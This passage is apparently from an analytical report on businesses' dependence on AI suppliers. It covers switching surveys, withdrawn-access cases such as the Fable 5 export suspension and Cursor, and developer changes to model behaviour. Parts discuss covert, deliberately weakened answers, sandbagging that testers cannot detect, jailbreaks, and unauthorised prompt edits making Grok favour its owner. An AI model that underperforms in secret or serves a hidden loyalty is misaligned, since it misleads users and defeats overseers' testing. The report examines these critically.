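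In May, the IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) warned that one attack could hit many banks at once because they use the same software and service providers. In July, the IMF's *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) identified shared reliance on a few cloud, data or model providers as the main systemic risk in financial infrastructure. Neither publication gives market shares. Adrian asks supervisors to map which institutions depend on which AI suppliers, which suggests that supervisors don't yet know. He also advises them not to favour a short list of approved suppliers, because that would push more banks towards the same ones.

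Nearly all leading models come from the United States or China, according to the OECD. Investment Executive's *Frontier AI is a threat to financial sector* reported that the ESRB has warned that this concentration exposes the EU to "strategic dependency and geopolitical risks". A French company that divides its work among three American developers could still lose access to all three under an American export ban.

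### Evidence of competition

Other figures in the same OECD brief, however, suggest growing competition. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 to 47, and the number of active models from 22 to 453. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80%, or roughly half each year.

The OECD also tracks the AI Economic Frontier, the best performance available at each price. Over three years, the number of developers with a model on this frontier grew from two to eight, and a model typically stayed there for only a few months before a better or cheaper one displaced it. Customers whom a developer treats badly therefore have several rivals to turn to, at least for work that doesn't need the very best model. Open-weight models add to the pressure on developers, because many companies can offer the same model and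 compete on price.

This is strong evidence that new customers have a choice, but weaker evidence that customers who have already built on one model do. Suppose both developers in the earlier example, where moving would cost the company $120,000, halve their price to $5,000 a month. If the company has two years of use ahead, its current developer can still charge up to $5,000 a month more than the rival, for a total of twice the rival's price. Competition helps such a company mainly if a rival offers to pay for part of the move, or if its current developer fears for its reputation among new customers.

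Cheaper tokens don't always make work cheaper. The OECD notes that agents use many more tokens per task than chatbots do, and using five times as many would cancel out an 80% fall in price. In the same brief, the OECD warns that companies may find it harder to switch as agents become more deeply connected to their computer systems, and that the current competition may not last if a few firms keep control of chips, data centres and data.

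### What executives told IBM and Zapier

IBM and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,000 senior executives in 16 countries between February and April 2026. The IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty* reports that 71% of them would find it difficult to switch their main AI supplier or model if they had to today. A smaller American survey seems to contradict this. Flanigan (2026) reports in *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core business operations* that 89% of 542 executives and other decision-makers thought they could switch within four weeks. Flanigan wrote for Zapier, a company whose software connects other companies' programs.

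| | IBM and Oxford Economics | Zapier |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,000 executives responsible for AI or technology, mostly at large organisations | 542 American decision-makers whose organisations pay for AI |
| Expectation | 71% expect switching to be difficult | 89% expect to finish within four weeks |
| Experience of those who had tried | 75% found it difficult | 42% had a smooth move; for 58% it failed or took much more effort than expected |
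| Loss of the main supplier | 81% expect severe or critical harm from a seven-day outage | 74% would lose a key function or rely on AI suppliers for most of their operations |
| Several suppliers | 73% | 44% |

Both companies gain if readers worry about being tied to one supplier. IBM's report promotes a platform that IBM is developing with the chip designer AMD to give customers more control over their AI. It also recommends mainframes, which IBM sells. Zapier's article advertises software for swapping one model for another. Respondents may still have answered honestly, but the companies chose the questions and the headlines.

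IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk* repeated IBM's statement that 91% of executives do not fully understand their dependence on AI suppliers, models and infrastructure. IBM's report says that 9% claimed an "excellent" understanding. The 91% is everyone else, so it would include executives with a good or modest understanding. IBM also reports that the organisations with most control over their AI protect 55% more operating profit from disruption. This is an estimate of losses avoided through less downtime, not a figure observed in company accounts.

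At least five in six of the respondents to Zapier's survey who had tried to switch still believed that four weeks was enough. Overall, 89% of the sample believed this, and 66% had tried to switch. Even if all of the 34% who had not tried believed it, the remaining 55% must have come from those who had. These figures don't support Zapier's interpretation that nearly everyone expects an easy switch and those who have tried know better. Many respondents must have had a rough migration and still think they could complete one in a month, which is consistent because a move can be unpleasant and take only three weeks.

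The surveys probably also asked people to imagine different things. In IBM's survey, 56% said moving core AI systems and applications to another supplier would take at least six months, and the average estimate for moving the data was 145 days. More than half of Zapier's respondents thought they could change suppliers within five working days. That is plausible for a company that uses a chatbot to draft emails, but hardly for a bank that has connected a model to its fraud checks. The surveys are closer on past experience, and in both, most people who had tried to switch had trouble.

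Many customers use several suppliers, but this protects them less than it appears to. The 73% in IBM's survey consists of 45% who mainly use two or three suppliers and 28% who use four or more. IBM found that the main reason was that different parts of an organisation had bought their own systems, while a deliberate effort to reduce risk came last. A company whose programmers use Claude and whose sales staff use ChatGPT has two suppliers but no backup for either. Zapier's lower figure of 44% may be more relevant, since it is the share of companies that use several suppliers to spread risk. Zapier also found that 42% of respondents, no doubt including some of the same companies, had contingency plans for price rises or outages.

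Fortune (2026) described a survey in which many business buyers were unsure whether they would renew AI tools they used every day, but tools that staff had built into their routines were harder to drop.

### What stated difficulty leaves out

IBM reported only "easy" or "difficult", so an executive who expects two weeks of extra work and one who expects to rebuild a whole product can give the same answer. To judge how much power a developer has over a customer, we would need to know how much money moving would cost and what the customer would gain by it. A difficult move may be well worth making if the new model is much better.

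The answers also don't show who is responsible for the difficulty. IBM's executives blamed problems moving data, technical ties to the old supplier, the need to test the new model, and legal compliance. A hospital that has to test any model before using it would still have to do that testing even if its old developer did everything possible to help it leave. Some obstacles come from companies that don't supply the model. *AI promise meets lock-in reality* (Wright, 2026) reported that the business software maker SAP had restricted other companies' AI agents from reaching data in its systems. Britain's competition authority is investigating whether Microsoft makes it hard to combine its office software with rival AI services, and has to announce its findings by February 2027.

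The people who have tried to switch are not typical either. Companies that would find switching ruinously expensive never try, so their difficulties don't appear in the results. The results also leave out companies that are content with their supplier, which may have simple needs and be able to switch easily. These two gaps bias the results in opposite directions, and neither survey shows which is larger.

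Statements about future spending are also weak evidence. In IBM's survey, 72% of respondents said they would accept a 20% increase in costs to keep several suppliers, but none of them had to pay it. Better evidence would come from companies' records of switching developers, including the hours of work involved and the quality of the results before and after, or from what customers did when one developer raised its price and the others did not.

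Neither survey covers private individuals. They can often switch to another chatbot in a minute, but they cannot choose the model their bank's website uses.

IBM asked executives about past events as well as expectations. They reported an average of six AI-related disruptions in two years, most often because a supplier's service had failed or been retired. They had also faced unexpected price rises, new restrictions on use, and limits on which countries could have access. But an executive could count a ten-minute outage and the permanent loss of a model as one disruption each, so the average does not show how much work they lost.

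## Case records: access withdrawn

Company statements and news reports show who withdrew a system and what customers could do about it, which IBM's count of disruptions does not, but they cover only a few cases. In the most prominent case, a developer cut off all its customers because of an order from its government about some of them.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defending computer systems. Less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Customers could use Fable 5 from the first day through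 Anthropic or through cloud services such as Amazon's and Microsoft's, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026).

At 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that day. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, kept running.

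The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic cut off Americans too because it couldn't tell the two groups apart. Under American export rules, letting a foreign national use controlled technology inside the United States can count as an export (a "deemed export"), so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A billing address doesn't show a customer's citizenship, one company account may serve staff from a dozen countries, and an API request may come from a program with thousands of users. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, adds that all these customers share one cloud service, which made it impractical to apply the rule to only some of them.

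The government cited national security. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, it feared that hostile actors would jailbreak the models, or get around their safeguards. Accounts differ on which jailbreak prompted the order. Stanciuc, writing three days after the order, linked it to one that a well-known figure had announced on X on 10 June. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* cites anonymous sources for another possible motive, a fear that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the jailbreak.

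Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. It said the government's letter gave no details of the concern and officials had presented their evidence only verbally. It also considered the jailbreak trivial. When it repeated the Amazon researchers' work with other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, wrote the same exploit code. If that is right, the order took very little away from attackers. Anthropic had much to gain from this conclusion, and the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check it. There is some support from the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, as researchers at its AI testing centre agreed, according to Anthropic, that Fable's old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

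Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. This objection is close to the procedural account of arbitrary power in republican theory. There was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be before a government acted, so neither Anthropic nor its customers could have predicted the order or shown that it broke a rule. Bove cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. The two sides were already in dispute over military uses of Claude.

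On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Bove. On 30 June it lifted the controls entirely, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, about 19 days after the shutdown. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer, and Anthropic promised only to restore those services as quickly as possible.

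Customers got back a more restricted product. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Subscribers could use at most half of their weekly allowance on Fable, and from 8 July they needed usage credits instead. The government also received commitments in return. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web. Anthropic itself promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and computing capacity for its research.

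There is little public evidence of what customers did during the 19 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice for them, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, gives some idea of the work involved. The firm told companies to find every program that might call either model, including programs set to adopt Anthropic's latest model automatically, and to disable those connections or point them at another model. It also told them to check whether a reseller was still routing requests to a suspended model. Moving the work to Opus 4.8 could keep a service running, but companies first had to consider their promises to clients, their data-handling rules and any testing that regulators required.

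The damage was probably modest for most customers. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few companies could have spent much on adapting to it, and Anthropic's older models were still available. The same order against a model in use for a year would have done more harm, because customers would already have built products around it.

Buying Fable through a different cloud company did not protect customers, because every reseller depended on Anthropic. A contract with another developer would have helped with most work, but it might not have helped customers who needed the newest models. DW reported that OpenAI was also asked to offer its new GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. Customers outside the United States had particular reason to worry, because the order was aimed at them and they cannot vote there. Canada's government had gained access to Mythos earlier the same month. *US foreign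 access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI* (Rieger, 2026) describes how Canadians took the order as a warning about relying on American technology. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, called it a "massive wake-up call". Gomez had a commercial reason to say this, since Cohere sells an alternative to American models, but the order also gave customers reason to take the warning seriously.

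### Developers that cut off competitors

AI developers have also withdrawn access for commercial reasons. Three well-known cases involve programming tools, a business in which the developers compete with their customers.

Windsurf makes a coding assistant that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. In the spring of 2025, news outlets reported that OpenAI was about to buy it for roughly $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced on X that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct supply of Claude 3 models, with less than five days' notice. Mohan said Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Windsurf looked for other suppliers of Claude, offered a discount on Google's Gemini, and told users they could connect their own Anthropic accounts.

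Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch event that week that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computers and preferred to reserve them for customers who would stay. Both reasons make business sense, but neither involves any wrongdoing by Windsurf. Windsurf's users lost a service because of a planned takeover that they had no part in and that later fell through. In July another coding company, Cognition, bought Windsurf and announced that Windsurf had full access to Claude again.

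A few weeks later Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself. *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025), an article in Wired, reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API and was comparing it with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. An Anthropic spokesman said that OpenAI's technical staff had directly violated those terms by using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models is standard industry practice, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests.

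The companies disagreed about where testing ends and product development begins, and outsiders can't settle that without seeing what OpenAI's staff did with Claude. OpenAI was in an unusually strong position for a customer because it had its own models to fall back on. A small company that Anthropic accused of the same breach would have been less likely to keep part of its access.

OpenAI had supplied models to Cursor, another coding assistant, for nearly four years. In June 2026 the rocket company SpaceX, which by then also owned Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, agreed to buy the firm behind Cursor for $60 billion in shares, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* dates the completion to 14 August. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end the contract and proposed 12 November as the last day.

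OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. According to OpenAI, Twitter (now X) broke its contract with the company after Musk bought it, and Musk has admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of any breach. The contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited period after a change of owner, and OpenAI said it was giving the maximum notice. The proposed cutoff date is exactly 90 days after the purchase closed, which suggests a 90-day period, although OpenAI has not published the clause. Cursor and its users had 76 of those days to prepare.

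OpenAI also had a commercial motive. It sells its own coding agent, Codex, and IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) judges that the withdrawal strengthens OpenAI against Cursor. This doesn't prove that the stated reason was false, since a company can both distrust a customer and gain from dropping it. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, responded that his company had trusted OpenAI as "neutral infrastructure", according to tbreak. Musk wrote that he couldn't care less. Within hours, Anthropic said that it would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, according to Reuters, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI To Cut Off AI Models For SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). A year earlier, Anthropic had dropped Windsurf over a possible sale to a competitor. SpaceX was also a competitor, through xAI, but Anthropic had a partnership with it. To predict a cut-off,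 a customer may learn more from its suppliers' current alliances than from their stated principles.

The loss looked small for Cursor as a company. Truell put OpenAI's share of the traffic to models in Cursor at about 5%, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*. But he had every reason to play down the damage, and an average is a poor measure of the effect on programmers who used OpenAI's models for everything. OpenAI suggested that they connect their own OpenAI account, install Codex inside Cursor, or go through another supplier such as Amazon or Microsoft. Connecting an OpenAI account means paying OpenAI separately from the Cursor subscription. A connected account, whether with OpenAI or another supplier, also works only for chat and agents that run on the programmer's own machine, not for Cursor's automatic code completion, cloud agents, scheduled tasks or command-line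 tool.

Part of the withdrawal began before November. OpenAI had decided not to supply Cursor with any future models, so when it released GPT-6 Astra in September, Cursor could not offer it under its contract, even though the old models still worked. In early September OpenAI still called 12 November a proposed date for ending access, said that Cursor might end access sooner, and promised to announce an official date once both companies had confirmed it. Truell had said that the two companies were talking. These statements show that OpenAI intended to stop the supply, but not whether it did so on 12 November, earlier, or not at all.

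### Models that people were attached to

A programmer who loses a model can usually get similar code from another one. Some people who use a chatbot for company or advice value the way a particular model talks, so they find it much harder to replace.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, its previous main model, from ChatGPT the same day without warning. Many users protested. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and the company did so. Free users did not get it back, so in Hirschman's terms voice succeeded only for paying customers.

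The reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. ITPro reported OpenAI's explanation that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. OpenAI acknowledged that losing the model would frustrate some of them. It moved their existing conversations to newer models, so they could still read GPT-4o's old replies but could not get new ones from it there.

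Organisations got more time. Those with business or education plans could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April 2026 in custom versions of ChatGPT they had built on it. Software companies that used the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o through the API had three months' notice. OpenAI told them on 18 November 2025 that it would withdraw the model on 17 February 2026, according to its *Deprecations*.

Huiqian Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 social media posts from the August 2025 campaign to keep GPT-4o. Lai found two kinds of complaint. Some people had built the model into their work and now had to redo that work, as the economics of switching costs would predict. Others described a relationship with a companion they could not replace. Lai found that the lack of choice did much to turn private disappointment into a public protest about users' rights.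 This suggests that some of the anger would have remained even if GPT-5 had been better in every way, which fits Pettit's account of domination.

For *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), Hiroki Naito read 150 posts in Japanese and English from the two days after the change. Some users called the model a trusted partner or even a boyfriend. Japanese posts focused more on loss, while English ones had more anger, criticism and jokes. Both studies drew on people who chose to post in public, many at the height of the protest. They are good evidence that some users were deeply upset, but they can't show what share of users felt this way or for how long.

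Something similar had happened in 2023 to users of Replika, an app in which people talk to an AI companion that keeps the same name and character over months or years. Many paying users had romantic or sexual conversations with their companions. In February, Replika's developer, Luka, blocked erotic role-play without warning, and users found that previously affectionate companions now changed the subject. The app still worked, so Luka had changed the service rather than withdrawn it, but many users described the change as losing a partner. In March, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February.

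Around the time of the change, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data because of risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The timing alone doesn't show that the order caused the change. If it did, a regulator in one country altered a companion for users everywhere, much as the American order about foreigners later cut off Americans.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) used the episode as a natural experiment, comparing reactions before and after a sudden change that users had not chosen. This makes its evidence stronger than a collection of complaints. After the update, users felt that their companion was no longer the same individual. The more strongly they felt this, the more they mourned the old companion and the less they valued the new one. In further experiments, Replika users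 reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn it more than they would other products. However, people who discuss Replika online are probably more attached to it than the average user, and people may react to a loss differently than they expect.

These cases don't show that OpenAI or Luka should have left their products unchanged. Families had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged the suicides of their relatives. If a model flatters people and draws them away from friends, it may do the most harm to its most devoted users, so their grief at losing it would be poor evidence that retiring it was a mistake. A longer notice period would have eased the loss for some users, but it would also have prolonged the risk for others.

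### How much the cases can prove

The cases differ greatly in how long users had to prepare.

| Case | Who decided | Notice to users | What they could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government, for foreigners; Anthropic, for everyone | None | Older Claude models and other developers' models |
| Windsurf, June 2025 | Anthropic | Less than five days | Claude through their own accounts, and other models |
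| OpenAI's use of Claude, summer 2025 | Anthropic | Not stated | Its own models, and Claude for benchmarking and safety tests |
| Cursor, August 2026 | OpenAI | 76 days, as proposed | OpenAI's models through their own accounts for some features, and other models |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | None | GPT-5; subscribers soon had GPT-4o back |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | 15 days | Newer models in ChatGPT |
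| Replika, February 2023 | Luka | None | The same app with a new restriction |

Cursor, whose negotiated contract had a clause on changes of ownership, got 76 days' notice, while individuals got about two weeks at most. This difference is what one would expect if notice depends on bargaining power, but seven cases are too few to establish a general rule. A contract would not have helped against the American government's order, which overrode whatever Anthropic had promised.

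The records prove that developers and governments can withdraw a hosted model at short notice and sometimes do. One documented case is enough to establish this. Competition and concern for reputation don't always prevent withdrawal, since Anthropic and OpenAI withdrew access while they were competing hard for programmers.

These cases are almost no help in estimating how often users lose access, because journalists report a cut-off when the customer is famous or the number of users is very large. If OpenAI wrongly closed the accounts of one in a thousand of its 2.5 million business customers each year, 2,500 businesses would lose access, but hardly any would appear in the news, so coverage would look much the same as if it had wrongly closed none. To find the rate, researchers would need the developers' own figures on closed accounts, with the reasons and the results of any appeals.

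Published cases also leave out companies that give in before a cut-off happens, because there is no cut-off to report. The request for Anthropic to voluntarily withdraw Fable became public partly because Anthropic refused. If it had agreed, customers might have seen only a notice that the model was no longer available.

Net harm is harder still to judge, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. For the Fable suspension, one would have to weigh the work that customers lost against any attacks that the order prevented, and nobody has measured either. For Cursor, net harm depends on how OpenAI's models compare with those that programmers chose instead, some of which may have suited them better. A study could follow users before and after they lost access, alongside similar users who kept it, and record the hours lost, the quality of their work and, for companion apps, their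 health some months later. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o created a rough version of that comparison, because individuals lost the model in February and some organisations in April, although the two groups used it for very different things.

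## Case records: behaviour changed by developers or their staff

Users may never notice a change in how a model behaves, although they notice at once if they lose the model altogether. Outsiders have usually learned of such changes because the developer disclosed them or the model behaved oddly. In one of the clearest cases, Anthropic disclosed the change on page 13 of a 319-page document.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

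Anthropic published the system card for Claude Fable 5, a report on the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, with the model on 9 June 2026, three days before the export-control order took Fable offline. Most of Fable's new filters told users when a weaker model had taken over. But when users asked for help building the most advanced language models, Fable would still answer, less well than it could, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) copied the original passage about these requests to his blog before Anthropic revised it. The passage gave as examples the systems that feed text to a model in its main phase of training, the software that spreads training across many computers, and the design of AI chips.

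Anthropic named three possible techniques. It could modify the prompt, for instance by adding an instruction to the text the model received. It could use a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal calculations, and therefore its answers, in a chosen direction. Or it could train a small set of extra weights and switch them on only for the requests it wanted to limit. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) reports that early prototypes caused repeated failures of reasoning. A customer might have noticed such failures, but would have found it much harder to detect a model choosing a slightly slower method or leaving out a useful suggestion.

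In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Even with such a small overall share, the effect on a few customers could be large. If the affected organisations sent 0.1% of all requests and received all the weakened answers, 30% of their answers would have been weaker. Organisations that build language models probably send more requests than most, which would lower that percentage.

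Anthropic limited this work mainly because Claude might speed up other developers who would build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but it wanted a technical barrier against those most willing to break the terms. A spokesperson also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the safeguards protected America's lead in advanced chips, for example by preventing adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips (*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026).

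These reasons would also justify an open refusal. The case for secrecy depends on a point Anthropic made when it reversed the policy, that visible safeguards may be easier to work around. Someone who gets a refusal can keep rewording the request until they know roughly what the filter catches, but they learn much less from a poor answer.

Commenters on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* disagreed about whether secrecy would have worked. One thought that Chinese developers would learn the pattern within a few hours and then treat a weakened answer like a refusal, so the policy would deceive only people with fewer resources. Another doubted that someone who had never seen the model's full ability could easily recognise the weaker version. The second argument is stronger for the first days after launch, when outsiders had little to compare Fable with. But over several months, a well-funded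 developer could have tested Fable on problems the developer had already solved and looked for areas where it did unexpectedly badly.

Critics objected to the secrecy more than to the limit itself, though many disliked both. A deliberately weakened answer can spoil research that a refusal would only delay. If a university group compares two ways of training a model and Fable writes worse code for one of them, the group may reject the better method and never find out why it failed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described worries that the restrictions would reach academic research. Anthropic replied that the restrictions did not affect the vast majority of machine learning work, but no one outside the company could check this while the limits were invisible.

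Other objections concerned power. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was using its best model for its own research while sabotaging everyone else's. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that developers use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Howard proposed that the company with the best model should not use it for frontier research but everyone else should be free to, which he believed would stop the frontier from advancing. It would not do so for long, because other developers could use the model to build a better one. The complaint about unequal power is stronger than the proposed remedy, since Anthropic was a competitor, wrote the rule and was the only party that knew when it applied.

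The backlash began within hours of the launch. By the afternoon of 10 June, Anthropic had told Fortune that it would make the safeguards visible. Flagged requests would now lead to a visible switch or refusal, as with the other filters. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize," its spokesperson said. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it improved the filters. Willison (2026) welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals.

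The switch was still easy to miss in some products. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that the coding tool Claude Code recorded it in a separate log, which people testing Fable had to search to find out which model had done each task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of coding tasks, Anthropic counted safety refusals in 20.9% of Fable's attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished those attempts. Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, which has the same weights and fewer safeguards. Under the hidden policy, an outside tester would have had a lower score and could not have found the reason in a log.

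Anthropic published a revised system card on 11 June. In its list of changes, Anthropic noted that an earlier version had described different safeguards, but it removed the original passage, so readers now have to rely on copies such as Willison's. The original policy is also hard to classify as open or secret, because anyone who read page 13 knew that Anthropic would weaken some answers but could not tell whether it had weakened theirs.

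### The disclosed limits in Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released upgraded versions of both models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. This time it disclosed that it was holding the models' ability to speed up AI development at the level of Claude Opus 5.5, a less capable model, according to *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu. Faisal (2026) reported in *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research* that Anthropic described the limits as caps it had applied in training to a narrow set of skills.

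Anthropic's June safeguards interfered with an ability the model already had, but only on selected requests. A cap in training keeps the model from fully learning the skill, so it needs no filter to decide which requests to weaken. Every answer comes from the same limited model, which leaves no separate event to report to the customer. Customers can read about the cap, but they cannot tell whether a particular bad answer comes from it or from an ordinary mistake.

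Two weeks after the release, developers accused Claude of sabotage. On 24 November Pietro Schirano, chief executive of the software company MagicPath, who had previously worked at Anthropic, wrote on X that Claude models would try to sabotage research "at every stage". The post drew 2.5 million views, and other developers described scrambled data and training code that did not match its documentation. One said he had reproduced the problem, but he had compared Claude's learning curve at 24,000 training steps with that of Google's Gemini Neon at 4,000. Tim Sweeney, head of Epic Games, complained that Claude had interrupted his work on set theory, then clarified that he meant Anthropic's measures against distillation, the training of one model on another's answers.

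Anthropic denied having trained Claude to sabotage anyone's work. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026) noted that the complaints covered a range of uses besides AI research, which fits ordinary errors better than a limit on one narrow field. According to Huxiu, Anthropic said that Claude makes mistakes and is sometimes too cautious, especially in long tasks, where it can stick too rigidly to rules it has set for itself. Some developers offered confessions obtained by questioning Claude about its bad code. These are weak evidence because a language model under pressure may agree with a false accusation. Controlled comparisons are better evidence. After the researcher Xinya Du corrected one such experiment, the gap it measured shrank to 7%, which was not statistically significant. A small effect is still possible, but the result does not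 support the claim of sabotage at every stage.

In November a widely shared post quoted system cards as evidence that Anthropic was secretly weakening answers about language model research. Faisal called the excerpt unverified. The excerpt closely resembles a passage that Anthropic published and withdrew in June, so the post probably presented an abandoned policy as a current one. The June episode made the accusation easier to believe. Once a developer has admitted to hiding a limit, its customers have a reason to suspect the next bad answer, and they cannot tell an honest denial from a false one.

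An independent tester can help settle such suspicions. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and a task based on training a small language model as fast as possible. METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain about this.

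The model's high score on the training task is evidence that it wasn't deliberately failing at every kind of AI research. The score is much weaker evidence against selective underperformance. To rule that out, testers need to know what the model can do with full effort, which they can't see if it holds back a little on every attempt. It might also perform fully in a test it recognises but less well for a competitor, or do poorly only on work that METR didn't include, such as designing chips.

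METR's observations date from 23 September, 47 days before the release, and concern a version that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". Anthropic could have changed the model before releasing it. METR also worked through the API, so it depended on Anthropic to serve it the same model that customers would get. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. After making these observations, METR finished a broader study of AI research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information. None of this suggests that Anthropic misled METR, but a test that METR ran under its own name on one early version can't give much reassurance to a customer who worries that Anthropic treats some users differently.

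### Grok in 2025

Anthropic acknowledged that the June limits were its own policy. It is less clear who was responsible for several changes to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers questions in its own app and replies publicly to posts on X.

In February 2025, users who asked Grok 3 to show its instructions found one telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, then xAI's head of engineering, said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, believing it would help. He blamed the lapse on the employee's previous job at OpenAI and said that Musk had played no part. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out.

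If Babuschkin's account is right, one person could change what Grok told the public about its owner, and xAI's own checks did not catch it. Otherwise, a manager approved the change and xAI blamed a subordinate. Users could not tell which was true, because they saw the instruction but not the record of who had approved it. They could at least read the instruction. If an employee had instead trained the same preference into the weights as a secret loyalty (an undisclosed disposition to serve one person's interests), nobody could have found it by asking to see the prompt.

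On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects such as sport. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, instructing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

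Musk had often made similar claims about South Africa, so many people suspected that he was behind the instruction. But an employee who shared his views or wanted to please him could have acted alone, and xAI did not publicly name the person responsible. The company's promise to publish its prompts was still useful because outsiders could then compare versions. However, they could not see any instructions that xAI added elsewhere or check whether the published text was the text in use.

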